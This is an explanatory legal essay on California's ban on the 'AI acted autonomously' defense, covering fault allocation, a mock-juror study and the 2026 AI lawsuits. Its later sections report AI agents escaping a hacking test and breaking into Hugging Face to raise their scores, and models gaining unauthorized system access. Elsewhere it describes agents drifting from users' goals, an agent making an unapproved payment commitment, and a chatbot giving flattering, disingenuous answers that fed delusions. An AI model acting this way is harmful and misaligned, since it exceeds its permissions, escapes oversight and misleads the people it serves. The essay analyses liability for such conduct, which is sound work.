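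Ayres and Balkin argue that the law demands proof of a guilty mind partly to protect human freedom. A speaker who could lose everything over an honest mistake may stay silent, so public figures who sue for defamation have to prove more than carelessness. Today's AI systems have no liberty to protect and do not censor themselves out of fear of a lawsuit. Ayres and Balkin also think that replacing a human agent with an AI one should not reduce the care a person owes.

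The proposal still has a drawback. A newspaper is not liable if its reporter carelessly libels a senator, but under a reasonableness standard it would be liable if its AI did the same, even though its freedom to publish is at stake in both cases. The actual-malice rule comes from the US Constitution, so a state could not simply replace it. The law also uses intent to separate bad conduct from worse conduct. California allows punitive damages for fraud and malice, and a rule that presumes intent from foreseeable consequences could expose a merely careless company to them.

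The privacy committee's staff cited Ayres and Balkin's essay and shared its view of AI as a tool. But the Legislature enacted only the premise that humans are responsible. It did not change the state of mind that each claim requires.

Mukherjee and Chang would keep those requirements and use the AI's design as evidence of what humans intended. They call this framework "Operational Agency", and it has three parts:

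- **Goals stand in for intent.** If a developer rewarded a model in training for getting around copyright protections, that is direct evidence of intent to infringe. A goal of maximizing engagement at all costs suggests recklessness or negligence.
- **Predictions stand in for foresight.** If the system's logs flagged a high risk of emotional distress, the developer can hardly call the distress unforeseeable.
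- **Safety design stands in for care.** A developer breaches its duty if a precaution would have cost less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss.

A California judge could admit most of this evidence today. Section 1714.46 would not bar it, because all of it concerns human choices. The weakest part is Mukherjee and Chang's suggestion that a developer should answer for risks described in its model's training data. A large model's training data describe almost every known risk, so almost nothing would be unforeseeable. They concede that courts would have to work out the limits. Their framework also cannot establish intent where there was none. For example, the Australian's request to get into a class is evidence of a goal, but not of a plan to hack anything.

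*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) proposes a third approach, which lists factors for deciding when a court should treat an AI's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose. It then attributes that conduct to the people or companies behind the AI, without making the AI a legal person. This would help a fraud plaintiff more than Operational Agency would. But a court would have to accept that conduct can be intentional when no human intended it, and AB 316 does not direct it to.

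### Whether an AI can be treated like an employee

An employer pays for an employee's carelessness on the job even if it hired, trained and supervised that person perfectly. A similar rule for AI would greatly help plaintiffs. If a human driver had accelerated at the road closure, the pedestrian would only have to prove that the driver was careless, and the driver's employer would owe her damages. But when XYZ's software is driving, a negligence claim requires proof that XYZ itself was careless in designing or testing the software.

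Ayres and Balkin think the two cases should have the same outcome. They compare a company that uses AI to a principal who is responsible for what an agent does on its behalf. Mukherjee and Chang reply that a legal principal-agent relationship requires two persons who consent to it, and the principal must control the agent. Software cannot consent, and a company has less control over an AI that devises its own way of carrying out a task.

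The objection about consent is correct under current doctrine but not a serious obstacle, because a court could apply the rule about employees without pretending that the AI had agreed to anything. Defining carelessness by an AI is harder. A self-driving system might cause fewer crashes than human drivers overall and still miss a road closure that any human would have noticed. If the court compares the system with a human in that one situation, the company pays for every such failure, which is close to strict liability. If the court looks at the system's whole record, an injured pedestrian may lose the case even though the car did something no sober driver would do.

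AB 316 does not settle this. The privacy committee's staff mentioned vicarious liability as a challenge that might someday need new law. If a California court adopted the comparison, the ban would probably rule out the off-task argument.

Contract law has long had a similar rule for software. Ayres and Balkin cite a Connecticut statute that lets electronic agents form a contract even if no individual knew about it, and California has a similar provision. A company whose AI agent orders 500 office chairs cannot get out of the purchase just because no employee saw the order.

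### When everyone was careful

Suppose XYZ ran every recommended test and added sensible safeguards, but the car accelerated anyway. The pedestrian's negligence claim fails, but she may still recover under strict product liability because the software came in a car. If the freezer developer was also careful and the court regards its agent as a service, the grocer cannot recover from anyone, even though an act of the developer's AI caused the loss of her fish.

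The privacy committee's staff asked what recourse injured people would have if a company could blame its AI. Even with the ban in force, the grocer might have none. The staff also wrote that the bill would keep humans "on the hook for harms they cause", but a person who took reasonable care is not liable in negligence, even for harm they caused.

Donald Hawthorne, a lawyer at Carter Ledyard, raises the same problem in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*. He says that if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk that AI agents will harm outsiders, companies and users must consider whether negligence is an adequate framework.

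A California court could treat the use of certain agents as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting, for which people are strictly liable. One factor courts weigh is whether reasonable care can eliminate the risk, which is Hawthorne's point. They also weigh how common the activity is and how valuable it is to the community, and both of these factors favor AI companies. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that he doubts courts would hold AI makers strictly liable under current law, as long as judges think AI benefits society. Without strict liability, plaintiffs would have to prove negligence in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, which is harder while norms of reasonable practice are still emerging. Calo still expects negligence law to push companies toward better testing and controls, as it has in computer security.

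Ketan Ramakrishnan, in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, defends negligence, with qualifications, as the main way for tort law to govern the makers of foundation models, partly because it is general and flexible. That flexibility narrows the gap, because reasonable care covers the decision to use an AI as well as how a company builds and supervises it. If a developer knows that its agent will occasionally shut down a freezer and that no safeguard can prevent this, a jury might find that the developer should not have put the agent in charge of freezers.

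Some harm would still remain, because many useful activities occasionally injure people even when everyone is careful. With AI agents, the total harm may be fairly predictable. For example, the freezer developer's clean test record was still consistent with dozens of shutdowns a year. Traynor's reasoning about manufacturers applies here, because the developer could insure against those losses and include the cost in its price, while each grocer has no warning. A court or legislature could extend strict liability on that ground. Under section 1714.46, the grocer bears the loss, because a developer that took reasonable care can defeat her negligence claim without the autonomy defense.

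## How fault is divided when the AI cannot carry any

When everyone was careful, the victim usually bears the loss. Often, though, several parties were careless. The developer may have skipped a test, the business using the AI may have given it too much access, and the victim may have ignored a warning. A California jury then divides the fault among them by percentage. Jurors cannot assign any to the AI, so they must place whatever blame they think it deserves on someone else. An experiment by Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (November 2026) suggests that they place some of it on the victim.

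### The victim's own share

Until 1975, a California victim who was even slightly careless usually recovered nothing. In November 1968, Nga Li turned left across three lanes of oncoming traffic in Los Angeles to reach a service station. A taxi traveling at about 30 miles an hour went through a yellow light and hit her car. The trial judge found that the driver was going too fast, but also that Li had turned when the taxi was dangerously close, so she recovered nothing.

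In *Li v. Yellow Cab Co.* (1975), the California Supreme Court replaced that rule with comparative fault, which reduces the victim's damages by her percentage of fault. The court chose the "pure" form, so a victim who is 90 percent at fault can still recover a tenth of her loss. Many other states bar recovery by a victim whose fault reaches 50 or 51 percent.

California State Assembly staff wrote, citing *Li*, that when a self-driving car hits a pedestrian, the car manufacturer's fault could reduce her award. That misstates the rule, because under *Li* only her own fault reduces her award. The manufacturer's fault can reduce what the software company owes her, but only for some kinds of loss.

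### Economic and non-economic losses

After *Li*, a defendant could still owe the victim's entire award, however small its own share of the fault. The California Supreme Court kept this rule, called joint liability, in *American Motorcycle Association v. Superior Court* (1978), reasoning that careless defendants should bear the risk that one of them cannot pay. But the court let a defendant who pays more than its share recover the excess from the others in proportion to their fault.

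In 1986 voters narrowed joint liability through Proposition 51, which added section 1431.2 to the Civil Code. The section, which appears in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, applies to suits for personal injury, property damage or wrongful death, and it treats two kinds of loss differently:

- **Economic damages** are verifiable money losses, such as medical bills, lost earnings and repair costs. Joint liability still applies, so any defendant at fault may owe the full amount, minus the victim's share.
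- **Non-economic damages** are for losses such as pain, emotional distress and injury to reputation. Each defendant owes only its own percentage, which lawyers call several liability.

The California Supreme Court's *DaFonte v. Up-Right, Inc.* (1992) shows how the two rules combine. A grape harvester's conveyor belt caught the arm of Mark DaFonte, a 15-year-old ranch worker. The jury put 15 percent of the fault on him, 45 percent on the ranch and 40 percent on the harvester's manufacturer. It set his economic damages at $355,000 and his non-economic damages at $300,000. He could not sue the ranch, because workers' compensation law protects employers from such suits.

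The manufacturer therefore owed 85 percent of the economic damages, or $301,750, which included the ranch's share. It owed only 40 percent of the non-economic damages, or $120,000. The ranch's share of those was $135,000, and DaFonte had to go without it. (The manufacturer was also due a credit for the workers' compensation benefits he had received.)

Joint liability can be hard on a defendant that did little wrong. In *Richards v. Owens-Illinois, Inc.* (1997), a California Supreme Court case, a jury had found an asbestos manufacturer 1 percent at fault for a shipyard worker's lung disease. The company still owed all of his economic damages, minus his own 2.5 percent share of fault and what other companies had already paid in settlements. Those damages were only $5,000, but the rule applies to any amount. The grocer whose fish spoiled has only economic losses, so if the freezer developer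 and the warehouse operator were both careless, she could collect the full amount from either one.

### Who can get a share of the fault

A defendant can reduce its share of the non-economic damages by blaming people or companies that are not on trial. HPY Law's *Who Goes on the Verdict Form* (2016) explains that in asbestos cases the verdict form can list companies that have settled or gone bankrupt, employers, the US Navy, and categories such as "insulation companies". No appeals court had ruled on the use of categories at that time. In an AI case, the list might include an unidentified hacker, or a stranger who removed an open model's safety training. Under the Judicial Council of California's jury instruction, the defendant has to prove that the absent person or company was at fault and that this fault was a substantial factor in the harm.

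The absent party must also have committed a legal wrong. The shipyard worker in *Richards* had smoked for decades, and the asbestos company wanted the jury to assign some fault to cigarette makers. The court refused to allow this because the Legislature had decided that selling cigarettes to people who knew the danger was not a tort. DaFonte's employer, by contrast, had been careless and was only immune from suit.

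An AI is more like the cigarette makers than the employer, because software has no legal duty to breach. Plaintiffs can therefore cite *Richards* to argue for keeping the AI off the verdict form, without relying on section 1714.46.

### Exceptions, and defendants who cannot pay

An employer that is vicariously liable for a worker's carelessness cannot use section 1431.2 to limit what it owes for pain and suffering, according to a 2016 appeals court opinion quoted by Alexi, a legal research service. If an employee carelessly gives an AI agent access to live records, the company has to cover the employee's share. In *B.B. v. County of Los Angeles* (2020), the California Supreme Court also denied the limit to defendants who commit intentional torts.

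Another exception covers defective products. The law firm Reed Smith (1998) describes *Wimberly*, in which a California appeals court refused to divide non-economic damages between two strictly liable defendants. The court limited its ruling to cases with only strict liability claims. A pedestrian who sues both the maker of a self-driving car and the maker of its software might therefore do better to leave out a negligence claim, since including one could prevent her from using the exception.

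When a case involves both strict liability and negligence, the jury compares them. The California Supreme Court extended comparative fault to strict product liability in *Daly v. General Motors Corp.* (1978). In *Safeway Stores v. Nest-Kart*, a shopping cart case the court decided the same year, the jury had assigned 80 percent of the responsibility to Safeway, which was negligent, and 20 percent to Nest-Kart, which was only strictly liable. If an AI counts as a defective product, jurors who blame it can therefore assign that blame to its developer, even if the developer was careful. In a case about negligence alone, they can assign it only to someone who was careless.

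If one defendant has no money, the others must cover its share of the economic damages in proportion to their own fault, but nobody covers its share of the non-economic damages. In *Paradise Valley Hospital v. Schlossman*, a 1983 case that Nguyen and colleagues summarize, a California appeals court raised shares of 10 and 40 percent to 20 and 80 percent. A plaintiff who was partly at fault may also have to absorb some of the missing economic damages. In *Ambriz v. Kress*, also from 1983, another appeals court approved splitting an insolvent defendant's shortfall two to one between a plaintiff who was 20 percent at fault and a defendant who was 10 percent at fault.

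### What mock jurors did with the AI's share

Nguyen and colleagues recruited 199 people in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each person judged two of four invented cases. In every case, the victim lost $100,000 and sued both the person who used the AI and Z Inc., the company that developed and deployed it.

- **Fake kidnapping:** A fan clones an influencer's voice with AI and other software. A scammer plays one of the recordings to her husband, who pays a ransom.
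- **Weight-loss plan:** A man with a kidney condition follows an AI's diet plan, which a friend got for him, and also fasts at the friend's suggestion. He ends up in the hospital.
- **Leaked manuscript:** An editor uploads an author's unpublished novel to an AI, which later reproduces parts of it for strangers. The publisher cancels the book deal.
- **Data loss:** A restaurant owner asks an AI to fix his slow website. It deletes the records of a neighbor's store from a server that the two businesses share.

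The participants first learned a simplified test of legal fault, based on carelessness, causation and foreseeability. The experiment then had three phases:

1. Participants divided 100 percent of the fault among the victim, Z Inc., the user and the AI.
2. The researchers told them that an AI is not a legal person and cannot bear fault. They divided the fault again among the other three.
3. They learned legal rules that turn fault into money. They then divided the fault once more while a calculator showed who would owe what.

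In the first phase, 190 participants passed the attention checks in both of their cases, and 69 of them (36 percent) gave the AI some fault in at least one. Participants gave the AI some fault in 97 of the 389 verdicts the researchers counted, or about a quarter. They did so most often in the manuscript and data cases (40 and 37 percent), where Z Inc.'s system had clearly contributed to the loss, and much less often in the kidnapping and diet cases (16 and 10 percent). People who saw more of a mind in the AI systems they used every day were barely more likely to blame the AI.

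One participant gave the AI 65 percent of the fault for the deleted data and declined to blame Z Inc. separately, because the company "wasn't directly involved in the deletion". This is essentially the autonomy defense, which the participant reached without hearing a lawyer argue it. Another gave the AI 35 percent but reasoned that the AI could delete only what the deployer's settings allowed.

### Two ways to measure where the blame went

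Three participants in the manuscript case happened to begin with the same answer: 10 percent for the victim, 40 for the deployer, 35 for the user and 15 for the AI. When they could no longer blame the AI, they did three different things with its 15 points:

| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three, at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| First participant's new answer | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
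| Second participant's new answer | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Third participant's new answer | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

Nguyen and colleagues call it "blame leakage" when the AI's share of the fault goes to the victim or the user, and they measure it in two ways.

The absolute measure assumes that the deployer should take over the AI's entire share. If the AI's original share was *a*, the total leakage is *a* minus the rise in the deployer's share. The first participant's answer has no leakage, and the second's has 8 points because the deployer's share rose by 7 instead of 15. By this measure, blame leaked in 71 of the 97 verdicts that blamed the AI, or 73 percent. The leaked blame went to the victim alone in 23 verdicts, to the user alone in 31 and to both in 17.

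The proportional measure removes the AI and scales up the other three shares until they total 100 again. Each party's expected share is its original share multiplied by 100/(100 − *a*), which here gives 11.8, 47.1 and 41.2 percent. Only a rise above the expected share counts as leakage, so the second participant's answer has none, while the third's still has a lot. By this measure, blame leaked in 26 of 95 verdicts, or 27 percent. It leaked to the victim alone in 10, to the user alone in 13 and to both in 3. The measure excludes two verdicts because the AI had all the fault, which leaves nothing to scale up. Both measures ignore very small changes.

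The 27 percent figure is the better guide to misplaced blame. The 73 percent figure is a fair measure only if a deployer ought to answer for everything its AI does, as an employer answers for a worker. Nguyen and colleagues set out arguments for that view without committing to it, and California negligence law does not adopt it. In the kidnapping case, nothing showed that Z Inc.'s system had made the recording the scammer used, so there was little reason to assign the AI's share to the company. Courts also usually scale up the other parties' shares when one party cannot pay.

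Even that figure may be too high. Everyone lost the option of blaming the AI at the same point, so no comparison group shows how many people would have changed their answers anyway.

The setting also differed from a trial. The participants were online workers, all with at least a bachelor's degree, who read one-paragraph summaries and decided alone. They heard no witnesses or lawyers and received no instruction on section 1714.46. They began with a form that listed the AI, which a California jury should never see. Applying the results to this law is therefore an inference. But jurors under the law face the same choice participants had in the second phase, and a defendant may still offer evidence about what its AI did, so some jurors will probably blame the AI silently and assign its share to someone else.

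The experiment also suggests that jurors agree more about which party was more at fault than about how much fault each should get. The participants had said whether each party caused the harm, should have prevented it and could have prevented it. In 84 percent of comparisons in the second phase, the party with the stronger duty or ability to prevent the harm got at least as much fault. But when a participant had given the same answers for two parties, the two parties' shares of fault were within 10 points of each other only 37 percent of the time.

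### The cost of the leak in dollars

The manuscript case involved only lost money, so here is an invented injury case with the same percentages. A company (the deployer) runs an AI agent that controls boilers in apartment buildings. A landlord (the user) tells the agent to stop the complaints about lukewarm showers, and the agent raises the water to a dangerous temperature. The water badly burns a tenant who had ignored a notice to test it first. She has $600,000 in medical bills and lost earnings, and the jury awards $400,000 for her pain. The jurors initially feel that the AI deserves 15 percent of the blame.

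| | Deployer takes the AI's share (10/55/35) | All shares scaled up (12/47/41) | Third participant's answer (25/30/45) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic damages, which either defendant may owe in full | $540,000 | $528,000 | $450,000 |
| Deployer's non-economic damages | $220,000 | $188,000 | $120,000 |
| Landlord's non-economic damages | $140,000 | $164,000 | $180,000 |
| **Tenant recovers if both can pay** | **$900,000** | **$880,000** | **$750,000** |
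| Deployer's final cost if both can pay | $550,000 | $470,000 | $300,000 |
| **Most the deployer may owe, and all the tenant recovers if the landlord has no money** | **$760,000** | **$716,000** | **$570,000** |

In the first column, the tenant loses 10 percent of her economic damages for her own carelessness and can collect the remaining $540,000 from either defendant. The deployer also owes 55 percent of the $400,000 for her pain, or $220,000. If the deployer pays both amounts, $760,000 in total, it can ask the landlord to repay $210,000, his 35 percent of the economic damages.

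If the jury instead adopts the third participant's answer, the tenant recovers $150,000 less when both defendants can pay, and the deployer saves $250,000. If the landlord has no money, the tenant recovers $190,000 less. Of that, $150,000 comes from the 15 extra percentage points of fault assigned to her, and only $40,000 from the 10 extra points assigned to the landlord. Joint liability protects her economic damages when fault shifts to a defendant who cannot pay, but not when it shifts to her.

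If a court followed *Ambriz* and made her share the landlord's missing economic damages, she would lose about $32,000 more in the first column and $123,000 more in the third.

### Whether jurors would game the rules

Nguyen and colleagues propose that deployers and users of generative AI be jointly liable for all damages when their carelessness together causes an injury. California already applies joint liability to economic damages, so the proposal would change only non-economic damages there. If the landlord had no money, the tenant would recover $750,000 instead of $570,000 under the third participant's percentages.

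Such a rule might lead jurors to invent fault by a rich company so that the victim gets paid, and the third phase tested this. Some participants learned that a defendant with even 1 percent of the fault could owe the whole award. Others learned one of three other rules with a sharp cutoff, such as one that bars a victim who is half at fault from recovering anything. A comparison group learned rules with no cutoff.

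Participants moved a party across a cutoff in only 10 of 258 verdicts under the rules with cutoffs, compared with 3 of 131 in the comparison group. No single rule had a clear effect, but together the rules raised the share of verdicts on the victim's side of the cutoff by an estimated 3.9 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval, 0.3 to 7.6). Participants who moved a party across rarely mentioned money. One raised the deployer's fault from 10 percent to exactly 51, the cutoff in that group, by assuming, with no support in the case, that the company had promised to keep the manuscript safe.

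This is mildly reassuring about the proposal, although nobody tested California's mixture of joint and several liability. California jurors would also have less opportunity to manipulate the result. They find the total damages and each party's percentage of fault, and the judge calculates the reduction under the Judicial Council of California's instruction on a plaintiff's fault.

### Developer, deployer and user

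Z Inc. was both developer and deployer, so the experiment cannot show how jurors would divide fault between a separate developer and deployer. Section 1714.46 provides no method for dividing it, as TechNet complained. Colorado has legislated on the question for some discrimination claims, and companies can settle it between themselves by contract, but otherwise the jury decides.

In *Acting with AI*, Yao offers a way to organize that decision. The framework examines the particular step that caused the harm and how it related to what the human had planned. It distinguishes three situations:

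- **Tool use:** The human controls each step. The ordinary rules on defective products and warnings apply.
- **Joint planning:** The human sets a goal and the agent chooses the means, or the AI recommends something and the human carries it out.
- **Drift:** The agent pursues a goal that no human gave it.

Yao's example of joint planning is a man who asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000). Yao compares the man to someone who hires an independent contractor and is generally not liable for the contractor's methods. The companies behind the agent would bear more of the fault if they let it make such commitments without a spending cap or a request for confirmation, and the man would bear more if he had knowingly authorized it to sign contracts.

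When a human follows an AI's advice, fault depends on how the system presented that advice. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 federal case in New York, lawyers filed a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had made up. Under Yao's approach, a developer may share the fault if its product presents invented cases as real with no warning, but a lawyer who ignores a clear warning to check the cases bears most of it.

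Yao would have courts tell joint planning from drift by consulting the agent's log, the timestamped record of its instructions and actions. From the log, courts should be able to tell whether a human set an overall goal, whether a chain of steps connects that goal to the harmful act, whether the act was within the agent's permissions, and whether it was high-risk and went ahead without confirmation. In the tenant's case, heating the water was a means to the landlord's goal, so this was joint planning, and it was also plainly dangerous. If the agent never asked the landlord to approve the temperature, the framework supports moving most of the AI's 15 points to the company and gives no reason to move any to the tenant.

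Drift is harder to fit into California law. Yao compares a drifting agent to an employee who abandons his work for purposes of his own, and concludes that the user is no longer responsible for what it does. In California, that argument would be the off-task form of the autonomy defense, which section 1714.46 probably bars. The user could get much the same result by arguing that he used the agent carefully and that the developer was at fault for building one that could change its goals without checking with him. Yao would then hold the developer strictly liable, but strict liability would apply only if the court treats the agent as a product.

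Yao also proposes a standard of care that would require developers to build agents that get confirmation before any high-risk action, show their sources and uncertainty, check during long tasks that they are still pursuing the user's goal, and keep logs that nobody can secretly alter. A jury can see whether a product has these features without having to judge the model's reasoning. Because the company most likely to be sued often controls the log, Yao would let courts treat missing or selective records as evidence of a defective design and shift the burden of proof to that company.

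The framework is better at separating users from companies than at separating one company from another. In the Davos case, Yao names the developer, the tool provider and the deployer as possible defendants without ranking them. Yao also acknowledges that nobody has tested the framework against court decisions, and that users may habitually approve whatever an agent asks. The framework doesn't produce percentages either. The boiler log might prove that the landlord never saw a temperature warning, but the jury would still have to decide whether that makes the company 55 or 70 percent responsible. At 70 percent, the company would pay $150,000 more if the extra 15 points came off the landlord's share and both could pay.

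## The lawsuits of 2026

As of 5 December 2026, no court is known to have ruled on section 1714.46. The law is less than a year old, and the most prominent complaint that relies on it dates only from 29 September. A trial judge could still have ruled on the section without attracting notice, because California's trial courts do not publish most of their orders.

The year's lawsuits show what AI companies argue when sued. Most of the suits come from people who say that ChatGPT harmed them or a relative, and in those OpenAI blames many other causes, but not an autonomous AI. The others were filed after AI agents broke into other organizations' computers while their developers were testing them. In those cases "the AI did it" is close to literally true, so they are the first serious test of the ban.

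### The ChatGPT injury cases

A San Francisco court is coordinating a dozen ChatGPT suits as proceeding JCCP 5431. The best known is *Raine v. OpenAI*. Adam Raine's parents sued in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the 16-year-old's suicidal thoughts in the months before he killed himself that April.

On 6 November 2025, the Tech Justice Law Project and the Social Media Victims Law Center filed seven more suits in California's state courts, including *Shamblin v. OpenAI*. Some of the plaintiffs are families of people who died by suicide. Others blame ChatGPT for their own delusions and allege losses that include debt, damaged careers and involuntary commitment. By September 2026, NPR had counted more than 30 suits against AI companies over suicides, mass shootings and other harms involving chatbot users, according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*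 (2026). Most of these suits concern ChatGPT.

The plaintiffs tend to blame decisions made by people rather than by the model. Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), for example, alleges that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, overruled his safety team to rush the GPT-4o model to market, and that the company squeezed months of safety testing into a week. Assembly staff described this kind of fault in their hypothetical about XYZ Corp. and its untested driving software.

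OpenAI answered the Raines' complaint in November 2025. It denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death, blamed his misuse of the product and invoked Section 230. Defendants in other chatbot cases have added a few more arguments, and section 1714.46 does not bar any of them:

| Argument | Case | Why the ban does not apply |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot did not cause the death. | *Raine* | The saving clause protects evidence on causation. |
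| The user misused the product. | *Raine* | The argument blames a person. |
| Somebody else committed the crime. | OpenAI's Florida mass-shooting cases | The argument blames a person. |
| Section 230 protects the company. | *Raine* | The defense has nothing to do with autonomy, and a state cannot remove a federal defense. |
| The chatbot's output is protected speech. | *Garcia* | The defense comes from the US Constitution. |
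| The chatbot is not a product. | OpenAI's Florida mass-shooting cases | The company is denying an element of the claim. |

Some of these arguments may fail for other reasons. In California, misuse completely defeats a product claim only if it was so extraordinary that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it. A troubled teenager confiding in a chatbot is unlikely to meet that standard. Less extreme misuse can still count as the user's comparative fault and reduce the damages.

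The ban would probably not apply to the oldest cases, even if OpenAI raised the autonomy defense. The Raines and the plaintiffs who sued in November 2025 filed before section 1714.46 took effect, so the harm they allege also predates it. But the older law would probably defeat any claim that ChatGPT is a separate legal actor.

Plaintiffs harmed in 2026 can rely on the ban, but they may not need it. In a California suit filed in April, a woman suing as Doe alleges that ChatGPT fed the delusions of a man who was stalking her. She had reported him to OpenAI, which called her report "extremely serious and troubling" but, she alleges, did not restrict his account. He later faced four felony counts of communicating bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* lists Doe's claims as negligence, design defect,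 failure to warn and a violation of California's Unfair Competition Law. OpenAI may blame the stalker, but Doe's report makes it hard for the company to call his conduct unforeseeable, and neither side gains by discussing whether ChatGPT acted on its own.

The ban could matter if OpenAI tried to explain why the model behaved as it did. According to the Lines complaint, the company later admitted that GPT-4o had leaned toward "overly supportive but disingenuous" answers. OpenAI could tell a jury that nobody had intended or predicted this, which would be evidence about foreseeability. If the company added that it was therefore not responsible for what the model wrote, the plaintiffs could object that this was the banned autonomy defense.

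### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. In mid-July 2026 it announced that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into its servers, but it did not yet know whose model the agents used. On 21 July OpenAI said the models were its own and had escaped from a test, as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports. Hugging Face said the agents had carried out tens of thousands of actions over a weekend.

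Accounts differ on how long the attack lasted. California's attorney general puts it at roughly two and a half days. *OpenAI Breach Puts Every AI Agent Deployer on Notice* (Rutherford, 2026) puts it at four and a half, ending on 13 July when Hugging Face cut off the agents' access. About 700 agents took part, according to a later complaint summarized in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026). They were trying to get data that would improve their scores on OpenAI's test of their hacking ability. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from attempting high-risk attacks.

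Other disclosures followed quickly. Anthropic announced that its models had gained unauthorized access to three organizations' production systems, also during cybersecurity tests, according to *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), a client alert from the law firm Ballard Spahr. *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents* (Mills, 2026) notes that Google and Meta have also reported uncontrolled or unexpected behavior by their AI. OpenAI's own list grew to include a May attack on RubyGems, a site that distributes software code, and intrusions into Australian government websites.

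Of the year's cases, these come closest to what the Legislature feared. Nobody appears to have told the agents to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI developed the models and ran the agents itself, so it fits the words "developed" and "used" in section 1714.46. The attack happened after the law took effect, so the dispute over retroactivity doesn't apply.

### What Hugging Face could claim

Hugging Face is the obvious plaintiff, but it has asked for compensation without going to court. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, wanted complete records of what the agents did and $100 million of computing power. OpenAI agreed to neither, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*. The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind* judged a lawsuit unlikely because the two companies had spent the previous two weeks praising each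 other.

Hugging Face has time to change its mind. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) gives it two years to sue, and California's Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act (CDAFA) gives it three. It would have at least four possible claims:

| Claim | What Hugging Face must prove about OpenAI | Does the ban apply? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFAA | It intentionally accessed the servers without authorization. | No, because the claim is federal | Nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended it. |
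| CDAFA | It knowingly accessed the servers, or caused access to them, without permission. | Yes | OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face. |
| Negligence | It failed to take reasonable care. | Yes | The losses may be purely economic. |
| Trespass to chattels (interfering with someone's belongings) | It intentionally interfered with the servers. | Yes | Hugging Face must prove intent and actual harm to the servers. |

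Negligence fits the facts best. OpenAI tested powerful hacking models without their usual filters, in an environment that failed to contain them, and a jury could easily find that careless. The ban would stop OpenAI from arguing in its defense that the agents did the hacking on their own. But the rule on purely economic loss, which threatened the rental firm's claim, could also defeat Hugging Face's. Hugging Face would have to show that the agents damaged its property and did not just cost it money.

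The federal claim depends on intent. Some parts of the CFAA cover unintended damage, but the intruder must still have intended the access. Cohen and colleagues ask whether a company can be liable under the act when the "actor" is an autonomous agent. OpenAI intended its agents to hack something, since that was the purpose of the test, but no one has shown that it intended them to hack Hugging Face. Its position resembles that of a shooting range whose bullets hit a neighbor's house. The range may well owe the neighbor money for carelessness, even though it did not intend to hit the house.

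Ilia Kolochenko, a cybersecurity lawyer, took a simpler view in an interview that The Next Web quotes. "Excuses like 'AI did it' do not currently exist" in law, he said, and a company whose security testing tool goes wrong "will be fully liable", even if another company made the model. He is probably right about the excuse, but Hugging Face would still have to prove intent, knowledge or carelessness, depending on the claim.

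### *Amazon v. Perplexity*

Three weeks after the break-in, a federal appeals court considered who "accesses" a computer when an AI agent acts for a user. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser called Comet with an optional AI assistant that can shop for the user. Amazon sued Perplexity to keep the assistant off its site and won a preliminary injunction, an order that lasts while a case is pending.

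The US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, lifted that order on 4 August 2026. Law360's *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot* reports that the judges thought Amazon was unlikely to prove that the assistant had "accessed" its servers in violation of hacking laws. The court reasoned that the assistant's user, rather than Perplexity, accesses the site, according to *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026). MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026) quotes the court as also saying that the injunction "would impair consumer choice". The court left its ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

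The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, welcomed the decision. Its article *Appeals Court Agrees with EFF* (Crocker, 2026) calls the court's interpretation "commonsense technical." Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026), published the next day, connected the ruling to the summer's break-ins. According to its headline, an AI agent cannot violate hacking law, but its user might.

That headline should worry OpenAI. Perplexity could point to a customer who had sent the assistant to Amazon. OpenAI has no such customer, because it was running its own agents on its own test. If the user of an agent is the one who accesses a website, then OpenAI accessed Hugging Face. That would still leave open whether OpenAI did so intentionally. The shopper's intent was never in doubt, because the shopper had asked for the purchase.

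The ruling is more useful to a developer whose customers run the agents. In a California version of the Australian gym case, the agent's developer could cite *Amazon* and argue that the customer accessed the booking system. Section 1714.46 would not bar that argument, because the developer would be blaming a person and not the AI's autonomy. The gym might reply that California's hacking law also covers anyone who knowingly "causes" access. It could add that the Ninth Circuit was only predicting how Amazon's case would turn out, and that a federal court's reading of a California statute does not bind the state's courts.

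### LASST's suit against OpenAI

On 29 September 2026, the nonprofit law group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued the OpenAI company and foundation in San Francisco Superior Court. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) quotes the group's central claim that OpenAI "is responsible for the conduct of its agents". According to a CNBC report summarized by Constantin, this appears to be the first public case that seeks to hold an AI developer liable for harm by its rogue systems.

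LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told WIRED that his group sued OpenAI because Hugging Face, for what he called "structural reasons", was doing nothing. He said the aim was to enforce existing law against AI companies, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

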